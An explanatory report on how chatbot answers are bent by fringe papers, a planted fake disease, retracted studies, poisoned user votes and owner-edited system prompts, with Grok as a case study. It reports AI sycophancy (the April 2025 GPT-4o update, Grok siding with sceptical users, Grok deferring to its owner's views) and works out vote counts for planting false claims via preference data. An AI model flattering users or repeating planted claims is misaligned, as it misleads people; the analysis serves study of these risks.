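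Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, built two chatbots that answer questions from papers on viXra, a preprint server that hosts work mainstream physicists mostly reject. Its name is a reversal of arXiv, the standard preprint server in physics. One chatbot covered gravitational waves, and the other covered the fine structure constant, which is close to 1/137 and sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure the constant very precisely but can't derive its value from theory.

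Two physicists on the team spent about ten hours per topic choosing ten papers. The team uploaded the papers to Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up with documents and written instructions. The underlying model, GPT-5.1, stayed the same, and web search was off. The team instructed the model to treat the ten papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream research, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra.

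The physicists wrote five questions about the constant and six about gravitational waves, and both marked the answers out of ten for correctness. On gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the fringe version 1.4. On the constant, the fringe version mostly scored zero. Ordinary ChatGPT called the constant's apparent connection with the golden ratio, $\varphi \approx 1.618$, a coincidence. The fringe version called the relationship exact and gave a formula from one of its papers:

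$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = 360\,\varphi^{-2} - 2\,\varphi^{-3} + (3\varphi)^{-5} \approx 137.035999165.$$

The measured value is about 137.035999. Someone who can choose any whole numbers and powers will eventually find a formula for almost any number, so the match is less impressive than it looks.

The errors about gravitational waves were subtler. In the fringe version, the waves exist and LIGO, the American detector, has found them, but they are not ripples in spacetime. An audit that only recorded whether the chatbot said yes or no would have marked these answers as correct.

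Collins and colleagues see no reason to think that lay readers would notice the errors, but they didn't test any. Their evidence is that the non-physicists on the team could not have told the difference without help. One of these is Collins, a sociologist who has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers and has twice passed as an expert in tests where people questioned him, so the claim is hard to believe for that topic, at least. Readers could also notice an inconsistency in one of the answers about the constant without knowing any physics. It lists ten derivations from ideas as different as sphere packing, chaos theory and knots in spacetime, and presents them as agreeing, but one gives 136.85 instead of 137.036. Few people would read an answer that closely, so the team may still be right about most readers.

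The study measures how a chatbot responds when its builder instructs it to prefer fringe papers, not what happens when such papers merely exist online. Using 15 papers instead of 10 made no noticeable difference, which is expected if the instructions had already excluded all competing research. To measure the papers' own effect, the team would have to upload them without the instructions, or leave them online and turn on search.

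All ten papers on the constant had been on viXra for over a year when the team ran its tests in November 2025, and the oldest dated from 2014. The ordinary version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, still gave mainstream answers, although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model had trained on those papers.

Ordinary chatbots did worse when a question had no mainstream answer to reproduce. Collins and colleagues asked several of them to write up an invented LIGO discovery, in which a neutron star of 10 solar masses spirals around a black hole of 1,000. Only one or two of the chatbots pointed out that neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none pointed out that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy black hole.

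### An eye disease that never existed

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly turns eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team published two blog posts and two preprints about it. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April and put its prevalence at roughly 1 in 90,000 people. The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), followed on 6 May and described a clinical trial.

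The authors and the disease were both invented, and the lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". *Bixonimania* reports a trial that recruited "fifty made-up individuals" and received money from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". The paper refers to skin types Q and Z, but the scale runs from I to VI. Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. The reference list includes articles on bixonimania dated 2023, before the team began circulating the name, so the disease seemed to have a literature already.

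Chatbots repeated the claim almost immediately. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said too much blue light causes it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. One chatbot gave the figure of 1 in 90,000, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. That number matches the first preprint's invented estimate, which helps trace the chatbot's answer to the preprint.

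Chatbots gave some of these answers when users asked about bixonimania by name. They were less likely to mention it when users only described symptoms. In Feltman's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, an interview for *Scientific American*, Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after the user had ruled out common causes and mentioned screens and blue light.

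Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how text gets from the web archive Common Crawl into a model's training data. But the earliest answers came within weeks of the disease's name first appearing online, which was too soon for training, so the chatbots must have found the pages through web search. Later answers could have come from training, but the published examples include no comparison with search switched off. The examples are also individual answers, so they don't show how often chatbots got the question wrong.

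The claim then entered a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*, in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes at an Indian hospital. It calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light. Patients with more severe darkening had reported more screen time, which was consistent with the invented disease. *Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026.

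Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. This is plausible, since a search could now return a journal article as well as the preprints and blog posts, but she doesn't report testing it.

By the time *Nature* reported the hoax in April 2026, ChatGPT was describing the disease as probably made up or a fringe idea, while Perplexity still called it emerging. The preprint server withdrew the second paper on 10 April for "fabricated and non-authentic content". Straight Arrow News reports that chatbots now largely identify the disease as invented.

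The chatbots' later answers are weak evidence that they have become better at judging sources. A search for bixonimania now returns news stories about a hoax and a Wikipedia article, so a chatbot only has to repeat them. ChatGPT's skeptical answers from before the *Nature* story are more encouraging, because there was much less debunking to find then. A proper test of newer models would need another invented disease that nobody has exposed yet.

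### Papers that journals have withdrawn

The bixonimania preprints contain many warnings in their text. A retracted paper is harder to recognise because its text may look sound and the retraction notice often appears only on the journal's website.

Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his team asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Running on GPT-4o, it referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. *MIT Technology Review* used the same papers in June 2025 to test tools that companies advertise for research. beSpacific reproduces the results:

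| Tool | Retracted papers used, out of 21 | Retractions mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 5 | None |
| Perplexity | 11 | None |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 | None |
| Consensus | 18 | None |

Consensus then added retraction data from publishers and from Retraction Watch, a database of withdrawn papers. When the magazine repeated the test in August, the tool cited five of the 21 papers, down from 18. The improvement came from checking a list, which is much easier than training a model to recognise bad research.

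Models identify few retracted articles from training alone. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles. The articles had attracted a lot of attention on social media and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, any detailed reason it gave was usually wrong.

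The models weren't guessing, however. All three identified the same 14 articles as retracted, while independent guesses at those rates would have produced agreement on about 0.5. Given only the title and abstract, they also rarely called a sound paper retracted, doing so in 28 cases against nearly 49,000 correct answers. So a model that calls a famous paper retracted may well be right, but its failure to do so is almost no evidence that the paper is sound.

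Thelwall can't explain why the models missed so many. One possible reason is that people discuss a striking finding far more often than its retraction, so a model's training data may contain the title and abstract many times without the warning. A chatbot that doesn't know a paper was withdrawn may still reject its claim. For example, it could fail to recognise the 1998 *Lancet* paper from its abstract and still answer correctly that vaccines don't cause autism.

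### How a model weighs what it retrieves

A search system chooses pages before the model reads them, and it depends heavily on relevance. Systems that match keywords often give each matching word a weight of

$$\log\frac{N}{n},$$

where $N$ is the number of pages in the index and $n$ is the number that contain the word. Suppose there are a billion pages, of which a million contain "eyelid" and four contain "bixonimania". Using natural logarithms, "eyelid" gets a weight of 6.9 and "bixonimania" 19.3. The four planted pages will come out on top for anyone who types the name. Signals of quality, such as links from other sites, can't help much when every matching page is fake.

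Relevance also favours retracted papers. A retraction doesn't change how well a paper matches a question. Gu's team had based its questions on the retracted papers, so those were among the best matches.

After fetching pages, a model may rely on whether they look scientific. Osmanovic Thunström gave her invented author a university affiliation because she expected crawlers and models to trust it. But chatbots picked up her blog posts too, so her experiment can't separate the effect of looking scientific from the effect of being the only source on the disease. The best evidence on form is the experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues described earlier, in which newspaper style gave a claim a modest advantage in training, but that experiment didn't involve retrieved pages.

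Models seem to respond more to explicit labels than to the quality of a paper's content. Thelwall's comparison set of ordinary articles accidentally included three whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". When the three models were given the full texts, they identified the retraction in eight of nine attempts. When models failed to recognise the famous retracted articles, they often gave the reason that nothing in the text mentioned a retraction. They relied on a notice in the text instead of what they might have learned about the paper.

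This makes it odd that chatbots repeated the bixonimania story despite the words "made-up individuals". Perhaps the chatbots never received those words, because search systems often pass on only an abstract or short extract, and the most obvious jokes are in the methods and funding sections. The April 2024 answers also came before the second preprint, and from much weaker models than today's.

Asking a model to judge the research itself doesn't solve the problem, because a model that reports errors in nearly every article can't identify which papers a chatbot should leave out. Thelwall asked the same three models whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma 3 reported errors in at least 97% of the articles from every journal it answered for, and GPT OSS did so in over 90% for most journals. A manual check of 30 articles found plausible problems in only two.

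A source's reputation affects models' answers, but repetition can outweigh it, as Schuster and colleagues found with their conflicting tables. The *Cureus* article helped the hoax in both ways by repeating the claim in a more reputable outlet.

### Invented subjects and settled ones

Bixonimania is an extreme data void, because every page about it came from the hoaxers or from someone they had fooled. Four pages were enough to supply the whole answer to questions about the disease. Pink eyelids have a large medical literature, so when the question was why someone's eyelids are pink, the same four pages only put bixonimania near the bottom of a long list of possible causes.

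A fake paper on whether vaccines cause autism would face far more competing information. A search would also return reviews, studies of millions of children and many explanations of why the 1998 paper was wrong, and the model would have learned the consensus answer in training. None of these tests measures how many fake papers it would take to outweigh this information. Collins and colleagues told the chatbot to ignore competing information, which someone who only posts papers online cannot do.

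A hoaxer could still avoid competing with much of the sound research by inventing a name. If fake preprints described a new syndrome in vaccinated children, a search for the syndrome would find mainly those preprints, however many sound papers exist on vaccine safety. The chatbot would then have to recognise that the claim is about vaccine safety and look for the evidence on that instead.

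## User votes and ratings as a way to change answers

User ratings can change which answers a chatbot's developer rewards in training, whereas fake papers change the chatbot's source material. In April 2025, ratings from ordinary users helped make an update to ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Those users had not coordinated, and the problem was ChatGPT's manner rather than any particular factual claim. Researchers have since tried to plant specific false claims through votes alone, and the method worked much better on multiple-choice questions than on open ones.

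### Where the ratings come from

Developers pay people to write and compare answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company's example answers come from people or existing models. It also says that the reward signals take into account whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers check some Gemini chats for inaccurate or harmful answers and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models.

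Many chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. When a user clicks one in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training in general, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Under a similar policy, described in *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic keeps rated conversations for up to five years and may train models on them. Trained staff at Google review feedback on Gemini, and the company uses it to develop its machine-learning technologies. Google's *Feedback* describes a similar policy for thumbs and preference votes in AI Studio, the company's site for developers. These policies permit training on ratings but don't show that any particular model was trained on them. OpenAI and Meta have described what happened when they trained models on user ratings.

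Public ranking sites also collect user votes. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, shows users answers from two unnamed models and ranks the models by which answers users prefer. It shares conversations with developers working to improve their models, after removing details that identify the user. As LMArena, it described the shared material as "just the conversation and votes". LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, offered developers early access to data on their own models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the rankings, drew on votes that the site had released to developers such as Cohere. So developers can get the votes, but none of these sources documents a particular chatbot that was trained on them.

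Automated graders, including reward models, supply the remaining scores. For maths and code, developers can often use a fixed rule, such as checking whether the final number is right. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this kind of training uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. But developers can't use a simple rule to check whether an explanation of vaccine safety is accurate, so they still need people or other models to judge it.

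### What Meta's users rewarded

Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a reply with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They used this model, along with separate helpfulness and safety scores derived from expert raters' judgements, to train two versions of a Llama 3 chatbot. One version gave hearts a small weight and the other a larger one. They compared both with a version trained without hearts, on at least a million real prompts each.

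The version with the smaller weight received 9.7% more hearts, and the version with the larger weight received 28% more. Both sounded more cheerful. But the second version scored 16% lower on helpfulness and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. The model had learned to say "bye" more often because people often leave a heart as they say goodbye.

The hearts carried little information about accuracy. The reward model distinguished factual replies from non-factual ones poorly, and Han and colleagues thought it was probably useful only for improving tone. A campaign would struggle to change a specific fact through such a reward model. However, users left hearts on only about 0.1% of replies, so someone who left a heart on every reply would leave as many as a thousand ordinary users who chatted equally often.

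### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

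The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this was one of several changes that together caused the sycophancy, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably amplified the effect because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives a figure for how much the ratings contributed, so they can't be said to have caused the sycophancy by themselves.

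A thumbs-up doesn't record why someone liked an answer. Similarly, *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that comparisons between answers don't separate an answer's quality from any bias it contains. If better-written answers also favour one brand or ideology, training can reinforce that bias along with the better writing.

On a question that divides the public, people may also reward an answer because they already believe it. If the frequent AI users in the KFF survey rated answers by their own beliefs about the MMR vaccine, about a third of their ratings would go against the consensus, even without a coordinated campaign. Because users often reveal their views in how they ask, a model could get the most approval by telling people who believe the vaccine causes autism that it does, and everyone else that it doesn't. Sycophancy could therefore affect facts as well as tone, although OpenAI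 didn't report that the update had changed any factual answers.

OpenAI missed the problem partly because its standard evaluations looked good before launch and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, among other measures, so it partly repeated the signal that the company had just trained on. OpenAI had no pre-launch test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went with the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

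Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try updates early, and revise its use of feedback to emphasize long-term satisfaction.

The episode shows that ordinary users' ratings can be used to train a commercial model and contribute to a change that passes the developer's reviews and reaches everyone. It doesn't show how many ratings an organised group would need. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and many of them presumably preferred agreeable answers on many subjects. A campaign about one vaccine claim would produce far fewer ratings, and most other users' ratings wouldn't support it. Its effect might also be harder to notice than flattery, because few people would check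 one medical answer against last month's.

### Planting a false claim with votes

Earlier experiments on poisoned preference data mostly assumed an attacker who could write both the questions and the answers that users supposedly rated, and usually tried to change a model's style or plant a backdoor. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) limited their attacker to writing prompts and rating the replies, as an ordinary user can.

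The researchers simulated these ratings instead of submitting them to a live chatbot. In the main experiments, they trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 200 malicious ratings mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. They tried to plant facts about an invented African animal called a wag, false financial news such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and a habit of writing insecure code. For multiple-choice questions, the model had to choose between the planted answer and a sound one.

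| Planted content | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the type of prompt | No effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No effect |
| Insecure code | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

The column for open questions is closest to how people use chatbots. On these questions, the model went back to its original answers about wags and share prices even with up to 2,000 malicious ratings. The planted false claims appeared only in a preliminary test where half of the 10,000 ratings were malicious, and then in 16% of open answers.

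When the researchers skipped the voting and put approved false answers directly into the training data, the model repeated them in 93% of open answers. Preference training can therefore change the facts a model states as well as its style. The voting attack was weaker because approval in artificial conversations carried over poorly to ordinary questions.

The result also depended on the training method. With DPO, the model chose the planted claim in about 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues describe these rates as comparable to their main results, but both are far below the 51% and 65% in the table.

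Unrelated ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 malicious ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time on multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share, as with the gibberish backdoor. They suggest that ratings on other subjects don't counteract the planted claim. The ordinary ratings came from a general collection that presumably contained little about share prices, so the test doesn't show what would happen if many honest users rated answers to the same question.

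A commercial chatbot would be much harder to attack. Zephyr learned only from a few thousand ratings, whereas OpenAI combines user ratings with other reward signals. The team also tested GPT-5, but they prompted it to write the planted claims rather than training it on ratings. It wrote them 43% of the time. Attackers may also struggle to control the outcome. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that preference data affects the trained model less directly and predictably than a numerical reward does.

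The planted facts were also easy ones. Almost nobody has written about wags, and the model had no way to check a claim about today's share prices. The attack on code worked best in open-ended answers, which the researchers think is because the model could already write insecure code and only had to do it more often. By that reasoning, votes should work better on a question where a chatbot's answers already vary than on whether vaccines cause autism.

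### How many votes a vaccine question would take

Suppose that a developer has 10,000 comparisons, of which 100 concern whether vaccines cause autism, and that 90 of those 100 favour the consensus answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds:

$$r_{\text{consensus}} - r_{\text{contrary}} = \ln\frac{90}{10} \approx 2.20.$$

If organised users add 80 comparisons that favour the contrary answer, the count becomes 90 to 90. Raters now seem to prefer the consensus answer only 50% of the time, so the reward gap falls to zero. The added comparisons make up under 1% of the whole collection but 44% of the comparisons on this question.

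When the gap is zero, feedback no longer favours either answer, so the chatbot keeps the probabilities it had before tuning and may still give one answer more often than the other. The table uses the earlier example, in which the model starts with a 70% chance of giving the consensus answer and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Contrary comparisons added | Share favouring consensus | Reward gap | Chance of consensus answer after tuning |
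|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 | 99.5% |
| 20 | 75% | 1.10 | 95.5% |
| 80 | 50% | 0 | 70% |
| 160 | 35% | −0.64 | 40% |

To make the two answers equally likely, the attackers would have to cancel the model's starting preference as well. If $o$ is the starting odds of the consensus answer, the number of comparisons they must add is

$$d = 90\,o^{\beta} - 10.$$

This gives about 128 votes for a model that starts at 70%, and about 886 for one that starts at 99%. Good documentation therefore helps, but less than one might expect, because starting odds that are 42 times higher require only about seven times as many votes.

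The number of contrary comparisons needed to close the reward gap also grows with the number of genuine ones. If 1,000 genuine comparisons were split in the same way, it would take 800 contrary ones. For an obscure treatment with only ten genuine comparisons, it would take eight. As with planted documents, material on other subjects doesn't affect the number needed.

### What stands in the way

The calculation assumes that the reward model learns about each question separately, but a real one also learns from thousands of ratings on other medical questions. Careful, well-supported answers tend to win there, so the model will probably favor such answers about vaccines too. If those ratings were worth another 100 comparisons at 90 to 10, the attackers would need 160 contrary votes instead of 80. There is little evidence for this protection, though. General ratings hardly protected Zephyr from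 the false financial news, and Hillel and colleagues didn't test ratings on closely related subjects.

Developers may also train on only a sample of the ratings they collect. If a developer used one comparison in 100, the 180 comparisons on vaccines and autism would shrink to about two. The split would still be even on average, since sampling removes genuine and malicious votes at the same rate. But two comparisons would have almost no effect on the reward model, so its scores on this topic would depend on what it had learned from other questions. The attackers would need to cast about 8,000 votes to get 80 into the sample.

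Submitting thousands of votes makes it more likely that someone will notice. The best public evidence on this comes from ranking sites. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated in simulations that 557 votes could knock the top model on Chatbot Arena into second place. Casting them would take about 35,000 prompts, because the site chooses the models at random. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) also found that hundreds of votes could raise a model's ranking. The site already had bot protection, limits on voting speed and a system for detecting malicious users, and it was adding a login. Its operators knew of no real attempts at manipulation at the time. These attacks would change a model's ranking rather than its answers, but the same checks would hinder anyone trying to insert votes into training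 data.

Privacy rules complicate such checks. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it, and Arena removes identifying details before sharing conversations. People training on the data may then be unable to tell that one person cast 80 of the votes, so any search for suspicious accounts has to happen before that information is removed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages about feedback don't describe any checks for coordinated ratings, though the companies may well have some and choose not to disclose them.

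Expert raters offer stronger protection if the developer gives their judgements more weight. Meta's weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and either 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. Suppose that a developer added up expert and user scores with those weights, and that the experts also preferred the consensus answer by 90 to 10. To cancel the experts' preference, user votes would have to favour the contrary answer by

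$$9^{0.7/0.3} \approx 169 \text{ to } 1$$

with the larger weight for users, and by about 4.8 million to 1 with the smaller. These figures are only illustrative. Meta applied its rewards to separate sets of prompts, so on a given question the expert score wouldn't necessarily have offset the hearts.

Written principles let a developer judge answers by something other than popularity. A grader that follows a rule requiring accuracy can mark down a false claim about vaccines however many users liked it. But a principle does little if nobody tests whether the model follows it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, but the company had no launch test that would have caught the update's sycophancy. Before a release, developers would probably think to test questions about vaccines and autism, but they might never test for a false claim about a rare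 drug.

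## Grok and changes made by a model's owner

Outsiders can submit ratings, but the developer decides how much they count and also controls the training text, the system prompt and the search system. Grok is the best-documented case of an owner using this control, because Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes it, has publicly complained about particular answers and promised to change them.

| Stage | What an outside campaign can do | What the owner can do |
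|---|---|---|
| Training text | Publish documents that may survive crawling and filtering | Add, remove or repeat any source |
| Feedback | Cast votes that the developer may discard | Set the rules for scoring answers |
| System prompt | Nothing, without inside help | Rewrite it for every user at once |
| Retrieval | Try to get pages ranked highly | Choose which sources the search favours |

In the earlier example, organised users needed about 886 votes to bring a model that gave the consensus answer 99% of the time down to an even split. With the same $\beta$ of 0.5, an owner would only have to make the contrary answer's reward higher by

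$$\beta \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} = 0.5 \times 4.60 \approx 2.30.$$

The owner could do this by changing an automated grader's instructions, without collecting any votes. But most of xAI's known changes were edits to the system prompt, which can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly without a full update (Fortune, 2025).

### Prompt changes from February to July 2025

In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025).

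On 14 May, another unapproved edit made Grok's reply bot on X bring up the debunked claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. That month, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI did not say whether the same edit was responsible. If xAI's account is right, one employee with access to the prompt changed the bot's replies across X, which no outside campaign in the earlier cases managed to do.

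xAI made the next changes officially. In June, a user complained that Grok had described right-wing violence in the United States as deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased and, as PolitiFact quotes the prompt, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The prompt required such claims to be well supported. Within days, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and temporarily removed the instruction.

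This instruction may not have caused the outburst. xAI blamed a prompt that told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison found that this wording did not appear in the history of the prompts xAI had published. The published record was therefore incomplete, although xAI had promised only two months earlier to make Grok's prompts public.

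That July, when users asked Grok 4, a new version, what it thought, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that Grok should align itself with its maker. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis, and The Decoder reports that it also promised to fix the underlying model. By this account, an owner's views can influence a chatbot even when nobody instructs it to follow them.

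### How far the prompts moved the answers

The *New York Times* measured these changes by using Grok's API, the interface for programmers, to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains that the reporters recreated earlier versions by supplying the system prompts xAI had used at the time. This method is better than comparing old posts because every version gets the same questions.

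By 11 July, the updates had moved answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But FlowingData (2025) quotes the *Times* as finding that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. According to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*, one update moved the answers markedly to the left just after the antisemitic posts, and xAI reversed it days later.

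Individual answers changed abruptly. On 8 July, Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite", and on 11 July it said there were two. When asked which political side had been more violent since 2016, the May version declined to answer without "neutral statistics", while the 6 July version said the data pointed to the left. WUSF (2025) reports that Musk complained when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. He promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of his concerns.

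The *Times* also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses without the public bot's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so most of the public bot's slant in mid-2025 came from its instructions.

### Newer versions on climate and vaccines

Some versions of Grok have also departed from the scientific consensus. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that Grok's third version repeated familiar arguments against mainstream climate science, which the climate scientist Andrew Dessler had not seen from earlier versions. When a reporter asked about the change, Grok replied that xAI's efforts to make it politically neutral might amplify minority views. (A chatbot's explanation of its own training is weak evidence, because it may simply be repeating news coverage.)

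Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested Grok 4.3 and five competitors in July 2026. In some conversations, a scripted user revealed views on the subject over several messages before asking the question, and in others the user asked it straight away. Two language models scored the climate answers from 0 to 10, where 10 matches the scientific consensus, but only one of them, GPT-5.5, scored the vaccine answers.

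| Model | Climate, no views revealed | Climate, strongly sceptical user | Vaccine safety, no views revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 9.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.84 | 9.82 | 8.44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 9.62 |
| Gemma 4 | 10.00 | 9.47 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.64 | 6.78 | 6.98 |

Grok's answers on climate were close to the consensus until the user expressed doubts. Most of its replies to sceptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is, and about a quarter sided with the sceptic outright. Pressing Grok for a direct answer moved its replies back towards the consensus by an average of 0.85 points each time, so it could still give the mainstream answer.

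The vaccine result is more worrying because Grok scored lowest of the models, at 6.98, even when it knew nothing about the user. Its answers averaged 5.21 with strongly sceptical users and 3.71 with moderately sceptical ones. Agreement with the user can explain those two scores, but not the 6.98. Timoneda reports the vaccine test as a supplementary check, and it needs repeating with another judge.

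These tests used the API, where the *Times* had found a neutral version of Grok a year earlier. xAI may have changed the model's training since then, or it may have added instructions that API users can't see. Timoneda can't tell which, or whether xAI intended the result.

An average can hide such a change, as a comparison with an earlier set of Grok 3 conversations shows. On a scale where 10 means abortion should be legal in all cases, answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2 for Grok 3 and 4.4 for Grok 4.3. Both versions rarely took a position with strongly conservative users, but when they did, their answers were firmly anti-abortion. If refusals count as 5, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72. Abortion is a value question, but an owner could change answers about vaccines for some users in the same way.

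Grok has also gotten a checkable political fact wrong. In late 2025, it claimed that Trump had won the 2020 election, according to Mint's *Grok vs GPT on ‘Is Trump fascist?’*. This was a public incident, not a measurement of how often Grok made the claim.

### Political lean in 2026

Several tests in 2026 found Grok further to the right than its competitors, though not always right of centre. The *Washington Post* asked chatbots for short answers to political questions and recorded which side's arguments they gave. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that Grok gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of answers, only right-leaning ones in 33% and both in 27%. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers. Gab's chatbot, which its owner also markets as conservative, gave only right-leaning arguments in 3%.

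*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 propositions from the Swedish election. Grok's positions had the lowest average correlation with those of the other models, at 0.627. Grok opposed a third legal gender, while the other models on average supported one. This differs from the *Times* result, in which Grok's answers on social issues had stayed on the left.

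The most extreme figures come from Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, which told models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The consumer versions of both chatbots refused to choose when asked directly, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. Grok cited X in 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. But in an earlier test on German elections, Grok-2 cited mostly official sites and mainstream news, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

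Parikh then switched off web search for 30 of the races. Without it, Grok made no choice in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three, while GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of the 30, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. Grok's preference for Republicans therefore depended heavily on what it searched for and found. Each API request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove, so hidden instructions may have influenced its searches.

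### Grokipedia as a reference source

In October 2025, Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of about 885,000 articles written by Grok. The company thus began publishing the kind of text that chatbots retrieve and developers train on. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, cite an investigation which found that AI systems had referred to Grokipedia as a source about 356,000 times by March 2026. The investigation also found that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing users' edits around April.

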